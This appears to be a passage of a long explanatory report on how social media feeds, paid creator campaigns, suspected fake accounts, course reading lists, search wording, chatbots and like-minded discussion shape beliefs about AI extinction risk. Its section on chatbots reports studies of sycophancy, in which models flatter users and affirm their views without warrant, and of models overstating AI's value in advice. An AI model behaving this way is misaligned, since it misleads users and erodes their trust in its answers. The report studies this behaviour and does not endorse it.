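All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching it off moved people by 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The switching-off group was three times as large, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect. Neither switch detectably changed people's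 party allegiance, their hostility toward the other party or their satisfaction with life.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the difference. Some participants used a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each type of feed. News organizations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11% in the algorithmic ones, while political activists wrote 21% and 27%, respectively. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched, so turning the algorithm off would not have undone the change.

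The experiment didn't directly test whether the effect lasts, because the researchers never switched anyone's algorithmic feed on and then off again. They inferred it from people who were already using the algorithmic feed and did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed when it was switched off. These people may also have differed from those who started on the chronological feed in ways the survey missed. The algorithmic feed is the default, so the people on the chronological feed had chosen it, perhaps because they like to control what they see. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry but could not rule out a difference in personality.

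In earlier experiments during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their measured political attitudes did not change.

The two findings are compatible because the Meta researchers only switched the algorithm off, and switching it off on X also had no detectable effect on people's politics. If the algorithm mainly affects people early on, by leading them to accounts they keep following, an experiment that removes it years later won't detect that effect. The platforms also differ, and the Meta result doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm ever had such an early effect.

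In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi also calls the results complementary. He thinks the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which on X in the United States in 2023 happened to be conservative content. In the same piece, the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán points out that the experiment covered only regular X users, so it can't show how the feed would affect someone new to the platform.

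None of these experiments measured views on AI, and they give no reason to think that feeds favor either concerned or skeptical views. They do suggest that someone who thinks their feed may be skewing their view of AI risk should check whom they follow as well as change the feed's settings. Opinions on AI may also be easier to change than party loyalty, though no feed experiment has tested this. The attitudes that shifted on X concerned particular issues and events, and many people hold their views about AI catastrophe more loosely than their politics.

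### No audit of AI risk in feeds

No published audit appears to have measured how the feeds on X, YouTube or TikTok treat content about AI risk. Researchers have audited feeds for many other subjects. *AutoLike*, for example, describes studies of extremist and sexual content on YouTube and eating-disorder content on TikTok. Many such studies use sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate a person with a particular interest.

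The same method would work for AI risk. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) describes an experiment in which each bot had an interest in gaming, food or both and watched about 500 videos a day for several days. A study of AI risk could have one group of bots linger on warnings about extinction, a second on videos mocking those warnings, and a third on AI videos that mention neither. Comparing what each group saw a week later would show whether the feed narrows, and whether it does so more in one direction.

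Findings about what a feed recommends might not stay accurate for long. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and often got different results. TikTok's system may have changed in the meantime, but some of the original studies also had faults, such as bots that watched a smaller share of the videos they were supposed to like than of other videos. The new study has gaps in its data because TikTok flagged some of its bots as suspicious.

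### Paying creators to warn about AI

Safety groups used to spend most of their money on persuading elite institutions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, some now also pay people with large online audiences. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, received just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration received 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow received 1.8 million.

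The Future of Life Institute (FLI), another nonprofit concerned about extreme risks, has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in Berkeley, required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, a topic that could include job losses as well as catastrophe.

These facts are well documented because the groups and creators described most of them openly. The article also discloses that The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, whose allies have an interest in how safety campaigners appear.

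Sponsorship doesn't always produce a more extreme message. Hank Green, who made a paid post with ControlAI for a science channel, told the newspaper that the aim was to show viewers a variety of opinions. He leaned toward thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". A skeptical blogger at fromjason.xyz complained that a Green video directing viewers to ControlAI left out the word "extinction", which appears in the expert statement behind it. Viewers of that video could have come away with a milder claim than ControlAI's.

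FLI has also bought conventional advertising. Huxiu reports that its "Protect What's Human" campaign, launched in February 2026, had an initial budget of up to $8 million. Two of its main advertisements showed children, farmers and carpenters and almost no technology. A recruitment page for the campaign offered teachers, builders, veterans and other ordinary people payment for each post they made. Huxiu also quotes a job advertisement from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, for someone to "build the amplifier network" of creators who would spread its material.

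The Huxiu article argues that both sides manufacture public emotion for gain, and it tends to describe ordinary publicity work as manipulation. A charity that hires a social media manager is not hiding anything. But the payments still matter to a viewer who counts endorsements, because ten people who post from the same brief are closer to one source than to ten.

According to Huxiu, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said in a September 2026 video that a lobbying firm had offered her a large fee to tell viewers that AI would destroy humanity. The firm would not name its client. It had already written the script, chosen the papers to cite and specified how frightened she should look. Hossenfelder turned the offer down and said that people also pay for optimistic messages about technology, mostly without disclosure.

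The only evidence for this offer is Hossenfelder's account. Someone probably wanted to buy a scripted warning, but the client is unnamed, so the offer can't be attributed to any safety group. The account also doesn't show how many other creators received and accepted similar offers.

### Paying creators to promote the industry

Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, the super PAC that wants light regulation. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED on Build American AI's campaign to recruit influencers, after a marketing agency offered Lorenz money to take part. The agency offered up to $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat.

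IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarizes reporting on a two-phase paid campaign. In the first phase, creators praised American AI in posts about family routines and productivity. In the second, they were to talk about China, and suggested scripts had them do so while cooking or looking after children. Some posts were labeled as advertising, but the label didn't always make clear who was paying. Several creators declined because the focus on China made them uncomfortable. According to The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), the campaign sought out "left-of-center" influencers. That source is a press release attacking the network, and The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies.

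OpenAI told WIRED that it has no corporate affiliation with either group and has not funded them. Its president, Greg Brockman, has given Leading the Future $25 million, which the company describes as a personal donation. Build American AI's director nevertheless called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist, according to Obsolete, a newsletter whose author accuses OpenAI's leaders of using front groups to fight regulation. OpenAI continued to deny being a funder.

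Build American AI also says that more than 500,000 people have signed up as "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used Google and Meta data to show that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads seeking sign-ups. The size of the list is therefore weak evidence of how many people would have joined without the ads, though the supporters may well be real people who agree with the group.

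The largest investigation of undisclosed posts relies more on inference. In November 2026, Model Republic identified over 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote articles about AI, in at least two dozen campaigns. It based this on the posts' shortened links, many of which passed through a tracking site before reaching the article. Some of the resulting addresses listed Urban Legend, a marketing firm, as the source of the visitor. According to its archived terms, Urban Legend pays creators for clicks and similar actions that it tracks.

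This makes it likely that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but it doesn't prove that the firm paid for each post, and it usually doesn't reveal the client. One post was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. For most of the others, Model Republic infers the possible client from whose interests the articles served. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic is published by the Midas Project, a watchdog of the AI industry, but Model Republic also reported that three of the promoted articles took a cautionary or pro-safety view.

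Few of the articles seem to have argued directly about extinction. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are too "woke" and that the United States should sell advanced chips to China. An earlier report, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026), had weaker evidence. It pointed to suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to restrict chip exports, but people who share talking points can produce similar posts without being paid.

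Industry allies make similar accusations about the safety side. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Wealthy donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety, but Sacks's explanation of the distrust is doubtful. The Seismic Foundation, itself a safety group, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to relationships.

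### Fake and suspected campaigns

In June 2026 Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project linked Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", posed as someone terrified of AI. It said an AI apocalypse was less than a year away and answered one warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911".

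Accounts of this finding vary in strength. The headline and text of The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* both say that Leading the Future funded the posts, but the text then describes a network "tied to people connected to" the super PAC, a looser claim. It adds that people affiliated with Leading the Future did almost all of the amplifying. In a separate case that spring, Johnston found that Build American AI had paid a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the service without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship.

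If the link is right, "John Doomer" favored one set of arguments and would also have led readers who believed the account was real to associate worry about AI with violence. Those readers might then have distrusted genuine warnings. This kind of discrediting sustains echo chambers, though here an opponent would have invented the person being discredited.

Covert accounts have also campaigned against data centers. OpenAI (2026) reported in *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* that it had banned ChatGPT users, probably in China, who were generating posts in the voices of ordinary Americans. OpenAI depends on data centers, so it has an interest in this finding. X later said it had found a bot farm posting similar material, but Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* notes that X did not say what the farm's other accounts were posting. 404 Media found hundreds of Facebook pages producing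 AI-generated images against data centers, apparently because the subject attracts attention and not because of a sponsor. These posts were about land and electricity, so they are only indirect evidence about how people hear of catastrophic risk.

Once readers know that some posts are fake or paid for, they may start to suspect genuine ones. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Obsolete reports that the post drew over 100 million views in a day, more than 50 times as many as ControlAI's SciShow episode, though X counts views more loosely than YouTube does. Elon Musk, who owns X, called the affair a "psyop". According to Huxiu, Coxon told CNN that friends had helped edit the post and that some people had agreed in advance to share it. Neither Musk nor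 anyone else produced evidence of a larger operation.

Evan Hubinger responded to Coxon's post with a warning that put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took the warning for either a blunder or fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. But Axios also notes that prominent figures had given similar estimates for years, including Musk, who has put the risk as high as 20%. Hubinger had added that the risk from models already on the market was still manageable and that the real worry was future systems able to improve themselves. Huxiu observes that this qualification soon disappeared from the argument because it was of little use to the people spreading the warning or to the people calling it a stunt.

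## How reading lists, courses and chatbots select arguments

Unlike a social media feed, a reading list gives everyone the same items, and the person who chose them usually had a purpose.

According to BlueDot Impact's *About this blog*, its mission is to "build the workforce that protects humanity". BlueDot aims its *AGI Strategy* course at people who "don't think the people building AGI have a serious plan", and describes it as a launchpad for a career in AI safety. On its technical course, BlueDot scouts for promising participants and introduces them to hiring managers. These courses need texts that explain the dangers and suggest what to work on. A text arguing that the dangers are small is less useful for this purpose, because a participant who found it convincing would probably choose a different career.

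The order of a list matters too, because readers judge later texts by how well they answer the question raised in the first ones. In the outline BlueDot was using in September 2026, participants study the race to AGI, the causes of AI progress and the pathways to harm before they reach "Examining the objections", in the fourth of five units. They therefore encounter these arguments as objections to the account they have just learned. If the course opened with Narayanan and Kapoor's case that institutions will slow AI's effects, the texts on loss of control might look like the objections. In BlueDot's favor, the lesson that asks participants for their own assessment comes after the objections.

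### What one course assigned

BlueDot revised *AGI Strategy* during 2026. The table counts the core readings that BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, *Unit 2*, *Unit 3* and *Unit 4* list for eight lessons from the first half of the year.

| Part of the course (date of version) | Core readings | Warn of catastrophe | Argue against it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, steering the race to AGI (April 2026) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
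| Unit 2, AI progress (January–April 2026) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Unit 3, pathways to harm (March–May 2026) | 9 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit 4, preventing dangerous training (February 2026) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 8 | 0 | 15 |

The sorting is based on title and general subject, so another person might classify a few items differently. It also uses a broad definition of catastrophe that includes a small group seizing power with AI's help. Counting only disasters in which AI itself takes over or kills people would reduce the eight to about five. The course outline in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* lists further lessons, including some on pandemics and infrastructure collapse, and their readings could change the totals.

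A text counted as "neither" can still support one side. Unit 2 included "The AI Revolution: The Road to Superintelligence" and "The Most Important Time in History Is Now". Their titles don't mention disaster, but a reader who comes to expect superintelligence soon has accepted one step in the usual case for worrying about it. The count also leaves out how forceful each text is, whether it is right, and what a facilitator said about it afterward.

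Skeptics appeared in the course, mostly among the optional readings. The February version of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* had a lesson on whether AI progress would accelerate, and its three core readings all concerned disagreements about the future of AI. One was "Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology", which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Participants therefore read these two critics' own words, but in a text about where they agreed with their opponents. The three optional readings were openly skeptical: "The case for multi-decade AI timelines", "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" and "GPT-5: The Case of the Missing Agent".

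In April, the *Unit 2* lesson on an intelligence explosion listed "Common Ground" as optional, along with "Lab vs. Life: Dissecting 'AI as Normal Technology'", a piece about Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. None of the eight lessons listed the essay itself. No core reading had the main purpose of arguing that catastrophe is unlikely. The core and optional readings together included three texts that dispute fast progress, but that is a different claim, since a person can expect AGI in 2060 and still be afraid of it.

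Many of the texts come from people who know one another's work well. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wrote three of the 23. At least five of the eight warnings come from the network of safety organizations and donors. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", co-founded Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute published "Catastrophic AI Scenarios". The research group Forethought published "AI-Enabled Coups", which was also a core reading in the *Unit 3* lesson on concentrated power. The careers organization 80,000 Hours made that lesson's video summary of *AI 2027*.

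BlueDot published the fifth itself. *Gradual disempowerment summary* (Chakravorty and Erwan, 2025) explains how AI could take over economic, cultural and political roles until people had no leverage left, without any sudden disaster. The summary was a core reading in *Unit 3*, and the longer work it summarizes was optional. So participants can also meet a concerned argument secondhand, although here its summarizers have no reason to make it look weak. Not every author belongs to the network. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, which Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr wrote for the think tank RAND, examines whether the logic of nuclear deterrence applies to AI competition between the United States and China.

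Other safety lists are similar. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, from a different course, has four core readings on projected progress. Two are chapters of the same work by Leopold Aschenbrenner, while "Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve" is optional. In January 2026, *Unit 1* of BlueDot Impact's technical course opened with readings under the heading "Building AI safely is hard". One of the 11 items in 80,000 Hours' *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025) presents the multi-decade case, and the curators say they don't agree with everything on the list.

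The safety research group Redwood Research is more open than most about how it selects readings. In its *AI Futurism Reading List*, the curator says the selection reflects "my opinionated views" and favors ideas that the curator and coworkers regularly use, and encourages readers to consider whether they agree. Newcomers can correct for a curator's preferences much more easily when the curator has described them.

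### Lists from law schools, philosophers and skeptics

A university course can have the same tilt even if nobody designed it to recruit. Open Casebook's *Threat 1*, part of a casebook on AI regulation, has groups of students identify what affects the probability of losing control over AI, who could influence it and what those people should do. Students can conclude that the probability is low, but they spend most of their time on how to respond. The readings do include "Counterarguments to The Basic AI x-Risk Case", and an editor's note suggests making it required. Here too, though, the skeptical case was written by a researcher who takes the risk seriously, Katja Grace.

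Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that skeptics of AI existential risk mostly make their case in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces, and that hardly any scholarly publications develop it systematically. The shortage partly reflects who has had time to write. A syllabus limited to journal articles would exclude much of the skeptical side, even though that rule has nothing to do with AI.

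Swoboda and colleagues rebuild three popular skeptical arguments as premises and conclusions. Their treatment of the Distraction Argument shows what can happen when someone else summarizes critics' arguments. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turns the attention of companies and politicians toward the future. They reply that there is no evidence the talk caused the investment, and that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both.

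That reply may be fair, but the argument is about priorities, so a student who saw it refuted would have learned nothing about the probability of catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues say they care more about presenting the arguments clearly than about matching any particular critic's words. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute. A student who read only their paper would know tidied versions of three arguments and might assume that skeptics have no others.

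Skeptics' collections are no broader. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes itself as "Analyzing AI as transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence." They have written two follow-up essays and plan a book, according to their guide to the framework. A subscriber gets a detailed case for one framework developed by two people, so the newsletter is narrower than BlueDot's core readings.

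Narayanan and Kapoor don't speak for all skeptics. In a comment on jasmi.news, a self-described AGI skeptic complained that skeptics were underrepresented in the debate, but also disagreed with nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor write. The commenter recommended their own 2019 AGI reading list as a guide to the "mindset" of people who believe in AGI. A reader could learn a lot from such a list about why people believe in AGI without learning much about whether they are right.

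### What a one-sided list is good for

The writer at jasmi.news replied that the post was meant to summarize the views of people who think AGI is achievable, not to cover the skeptics or settle a debate. That is a reasonable defense, and a version of it applies to courses. A course on earthquake engineering doesn't have to devote its first week to whether earthquakes happen. People who want to work on AI safety need to know how systems exploit badly specified goals and how researchers test for deception, and debating whether the field should exist leaves less time to teach that. The work could also be worthwhile at a low p(doom), since many people would want some engineers working on even a 2% chance of extinction.

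The defense is weaker for an introductory course. Experts still disagree about AI catastrophe, whereas nobody doubts that earthquakes happen. BlueDot also says that it has trained 12,000 people and that newcomers are one of the three intended audiences for *AGI Strategy*. For many newcomers, the course will be the first, and possibly the only, long treatment of the question they encounter.

Someone who finishes a one-sided list can claim to understand one side's case and judge each of its arguments on its merits. But they can't conclude that few good objections exist just because they encountered few. Their classmates' agreement isn't independent support either, because the classmates applied for the same course and read the same texts. The same limits apply to someone who has read every issue of a skeptical newsletter and noticed that people worried about AI never seem to have an answer.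 Even a list that pairs two opposing essays is inadequate if it lets each student choose just one to read.

### The wording of a search

A reader who notices these gaps will probably turn to a search engine, where their search terms partly determine which arguments they find. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) report 21 studies, with nearly 10,000 participants in total, of what they call the narrow search effect. People tend to choose search terms that lean toward what they already believe, and the search engine returns pages that match those terms. As a result, their beliefs change less than they would have after a broader search.

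None of the studies was about AI risk. Their topics included caffeine, gas prices, crime, bitcoin and nuclear energy, on which most people's views are fairly easy to change.

In the first study, participants rated their beliefs on six topics and then wrote a search term for each. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the terms favored one side, and the direction correlated only weakly with the person's prior belief (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was stronger (0.34) when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, so the slant was mostly unintentional.

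Leung and Urminsky tested the effect of slanted searches by assigning search terms at random. Some participants googled "Nuclear energy is good" and others "Nuclear energy is bad", and then everyone rated nuclear energy. The two groups' ratings differed by 1.39 standard deviations, which means the average person in the "good" group was more favorable than about 92% of the "bad" group. Other topics showed smaller gaps, down to 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates. When people on the caffeine topic saw identical results under different search terms, their beliefs did not differ, so the gap came from the search results rather than the terms alone.

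Slanted searches can strongly affect beliefs, but they are fairly uncommon, which limits how much they can explain why people keep their views. In a later study, participants gave their views on caffeine, searched in their own words and gave their views again. Prior beliefs strongly predicted later ones, but the slant of the search term accounted for only about 7% of that connection. Most of it must have come from something else, such as knowledge participants already had.

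In a study of 130 people, those who searched twice ended up no less tied to their original beliefs than those who searched once. The MIRI commenter's advice that suspicious readers spend a few more minutes searching therefore depends on them searching differently the second time. Asking people beforehand to imagine how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs worked better, roughly halving the gap between the groups from 1.67 points to 0.87 on the rating scale.

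Beliefs also shifted when Leung and Urminsky secretly mixed broader results into people's searches, and people found the results just as useful and relevant. The studies did not score anyone's final beliefs for accuracy, so they don't show whether the shifts brought people closer to the truth. Leung and Urminsky expect the effect to be weaker among people with strong views, which would include many committed members of both camps on AI risk but probably not someone looking the subject up for the first time.

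### Chatbots that agree with the user

Leung and Urminsky repeated the test with ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot. Its answers usually mentioned the other side, but people who read the answer to "nuclear energy is good" finished half a standard deviation more favorable toward nuclear energy than people who read the answer to the opposite query, a little over a third of the gap with Google. The AI-assisted version of Microsoft's search engine Bing sometimes did better by rewriting the query, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". It did so inconsistently, and the effect reappeared when the topic was caffeine.

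A chatbot's answer can also depend on who is asking. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI systems to agree with users even when agreement isn't warranted. Researchers use the word for quite different behaviors, and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists accepting false claims, siding with users in personal conflicts, supporting their existing political views and failing to question how they frame a request for advice. On AI risk, support for a user's existing views is harder to detect than acceptance of a false claim, because no one can look up the true probability of catastrophe.

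Sycophancy is still common. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 on 30 tasks and found that, on average across the two models, responses tended to agree with users and flatter them. It found no substantial trend toward greater sycophancy over time among a wider set of models. Another chatbot, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, rated the responses, so the scores depend partly on its standard for flattery.

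Chatbots tend to agree with users partly because the human ratings that companies use to improve them reward agreeable answers, as *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) explains. The paper also describes an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which a chatbot that fully affirmed users' opinions made them more inclined to justify themselves, less willing to repair relationships with other people, and more trusting of the chatbot. Those conversations were about personal matters. If the same happened with AI risk, people would trust a chatbot more for affirming their existing views, even though they would learn less from it.

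People can recognize sycophancy when it is blatant. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots that were high or low in sycophancy. In conversations about moral questions, the highly sycophantic chatbots averaged 4.36 for uncritical agreement and the less sycophantic ones averaged 2.39. The gap was smaller in personal conversations, where the less sycophantic chatbots averaged 3.04. An ordinary chatbot that agrees only slightly too often would presumably be harder to spot.

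Chatbot sycophancy can reinforce either concern or skepticism about AI risk, depending on the user. A concerned user and a skeptical one could consult the same model and both come away reassured that they were right, and neither would know this had happened unless they compared answers.

### Do chatbots favor AI?

A model might also lean one way regardless of what the user thinks. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested 11 models, seven with downloadable weights and four without. They asked 100 questions about what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose and what kind of company to start. The questions didn't mention AI, but 75% of the models' five-item answers included it, usually in first place. This doesn't establish a bias, because nobody knows how often good advice would include AI.

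Trabelsi and colleagues therefore compared the models' estimates with official records. The models overestimated salaries by 11% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. Giving a job an AI title and changing nothing else raised the predicted salary by 10%, while the real difference between matched jobs was under 3%. The models also overestimated how many degrees and other credentials AI programs award, by about 28% more than they did for similar computing programs. All 11 models showed the same bias on both salaries and credentials, so it isn't limited to one company's models.

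The implication for p(doom) is less clear. A model that overrates AI's economic importance might make AI sound beneficial, which would help skeptics of catastrophe. It might equally make AI sound powerful, which the case for catastrophe requires. Trabelsi and colleagues cite a survey by Bojic and colleagues in which models' answers about AGI were more positive than people's. That evidence is more relevant, but a positive attitude toward AGI is not an estimate of extinction risk. Trabelsi and colleagues' own experiments did not test whether a company's model repeats the company's position on catastrophe. Readers who want to check can put the same question to models from companies that disagree, such as Anthropic and Meta.

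### Two ways to ask about extinction

Suppose two people with the same view of AI risk want to know how likely AI is to cause human extinction. One types "why AI could wipe out humanity" and the other types "why AI doom is hype". The narrow search effect predicts that the first will mostly find warnings and become more worried, while the second will mostly find rebuttals and become less worried. If the effect were as large for AI risk as it was for nuclear energy with ChatGPT 3.5, the average person who typed the first query would end up more worried than about 69% of those who typed the second. Current chatbots may give broader answers than that model did, which would narrow the gap.

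Stating an opinion when asking a chatbot a question should bias its answer further. Research on sycophancy suggests that "I'm sure AI will kill us all, am I right?" will get a more alarming answer than a neutral question would, and "I think the doomers are ridiculous, am I right?" a more soothing one.

In their final study, Leung and Urminsky had people ask a chatbot how age affects mental ability. One version gave the most relevant answer, and the other was instructions-based, offering a balanced view with pros, cons and several perspectives. People who got the broader answers came away with noticeably more positive beliefs about aging and rated the answers just as useful. This suggests that a reader would do better to ask a chatbot for the best arguments for and against AI causing human extinction, without giving their own opinion. The answer may give each side three bullet points, but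 that layout comes from the request for balance and is no evidence that the two sides are equally strong.

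## What discussion among like-minded people adds

People who have finished a course on AI safety, or read many articles ridiculing the field, often want to talk about what they read, and the people they talk to have usually read similar things. Psychologists have found that such conversations can push people's opinions further in the direction they already leaned.

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought 63 Colorado citizens together in groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and the others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. By the end, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative. Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006) reported in a working-paper version that disagreement within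 the groups also shrank.

*Group polarization* is the tendency of a like-minded group to end a discussion with a more extreme average view than it began with. It can happen within a single group, unlike "polarization" in the everyday sense, which means two camps moving apart.

The effect also appears outside American politics. In a 1969 experiment, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had French students discuss Charles de Gaulle, whom they liked, and Americans, whom they didn't. Afterward, the students liked de Gaulle more and Americans less. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the experiment suggested that polarization is likely when participants feel personally involved in the subject. People discussing AI catastrophe would often feel that way, since some have built careers on preventing it and others on the technology that would cause it.

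A group's average can become more extreme even if most of its members stay where they were. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude reviewed experiments and found that shifts occurred mainly when most members started on one side and a few on the other. They proposed that the minority was moving toward the majority. Suppose four people have a p(doom) of 60% and a fifth has one of 10%, for an average of 50%. If the fifth person moves up to 50%, the average rises to 58%, even though none of the other four has become more worried.

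Nobody appears to have repeated the Colorado experiment with people who share a view of AI risk, so applying its results to p(doom) means extrapolating from political questions.

### New arguments or group norms?

According to *persuasive arguments theory*, like-minded groups polarize because of the information their members exchange. Members mostly know arguments for the view they share, but they don't all know the same ones. When they talk, each hears new arguments, most of which support that view.

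According to *social comparison theory*, discussion makes views more extreme because people want to match or outdo the group's norm. Someone who thought a p(doom) of 20% was daringly high learns that everyone else says 40%, and moves up. In a skeptical group, someone who was willing to grant a 5% risk might drop to 1% after noticing that nobody else takes the subject seriously.

Both theories predict that a like-minded group will polarize, so the psychologists Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein tested divided groups. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates, in which each group had two subgroups of similar size that favored opposite sides. The subgroups should move apart if people mainly try to keep up with their own side, but closer together if people respond to arguments, because each subgroup hears arguments that are new to it.

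The subgroups moved much closer together, while the group's average made the usual shift toward an extreme, though a relatively small one. Both can happen at once. If half a group starts at 80% and the other half at 30%, and they finish at 65% and 50%, the gap shrinks from 50 points to 15 while the average rises from 55% to 57.5%. The subgroups converged less on popular topics, as persuasive arguments theory predicts, because people are more likely to have already heard the arguments on those topics.

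Burnstein and Vinokur also reinterpreted evidence that had seemed to favor social comparison. When people choose between a risky option and a safe one, their own choices tend to be more extreme than those they expect from others, and they admire choices more extreme than their own. This looked like a wish to stay ahead of the group. *What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do with group induced shifts in choice* describes two experiments with 122 female undergraduates and offers another explanation. On this account, the students expected milder choices from others because they were less certain what others would choose, and they admired extreme choices because they assumed anyone who made one must have persuasive reasons.

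The psychologists Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron objected in 1977 that both processes matter, since comparison motivates people to shift and arguments make shifting easier. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments alone were an adequate explanation.

In 1986 Daniel Isenberg combined the results of published experiments and concluded that hearing arguments and comparing views with others both make groups more extreme, with arguments tending to have the larger effect. A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, says that both theories "have stood the test of time". *Conformity in Groups* (Levitan and Verhulst, 2015) found that learning other people's views can change the attitudes a person expresses, even in the long term, without any discussion or exchange of arguments. Its experiments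 are about conformity in general, so they show that comparison can change people's expressed attitudes but not that it makes groups more extreme.

Someone whose p(doom) rose after a discussion has learned something about AI if new arguments caused the rise, although those arguments may have been a lopsided sample. If they were just matching the group, they have learned only what the others think.

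### Counting the arguments in a room

Suppose five people each know three arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe and one argument that it won't. How much they learn from one another depends on how much their arguments overlap. The table shows how many arguments on each side each person knows after everyone has shared all of theirs.

| | Everyone knows the same argument against | Everyone knows a different argument against |
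|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the same three arguments for | 3 for, 1 against | 3 for, 5 against |
| Everyone knows three different arguments for | 15 for, 1 against | 15 for, 5 against |

Discussion is most lopsided when members know different arguments for catastrophe but the same argument against it, because each person then hears twelve new reasons to worry and no new reason not to. This could easily happen in a concerned group whose members have read different papers on AI risk but have all picked up the same objection, such as that people can always switch a dangerous system off. The reverse could happen in a skeptical group whose members know different weaknesses of current AI systems but only one argument for danger, perhaps from a film.

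If the arguments against catastrophe also differ, everyone will have heard fifteen for and five against, which is still three to one. People who averaged the arguments wouldn't change their minds, but people who added them up would become more worried. Hinsz and Davis (1984) varied the number and persuasiveness of arguments in an experiment, reported in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, and found that both influenced polarization. They concluded that a version of the theory based on weighted averages was incomplete because it didn't account for the number of arguments. A group might therefore polarize even if the balance of arguments its members have heard stays the same.

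When everyone in a group already knows the same arguments, discussion gives them no new ones. This is nearly true of course members who have all done the same reading, so persuasive arguments theory predicts that discussing the reading will polarize them little, although the reading itself may already have done so.

They might still become more extreme by repeating themselves. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each member of a group spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. Speaking about it repeatedly made people's views more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. By this account, someone who explains the case for AI risk to newcomers every week, or explains every week why it is nonsense, could become more certain without learning any new reason for their view.

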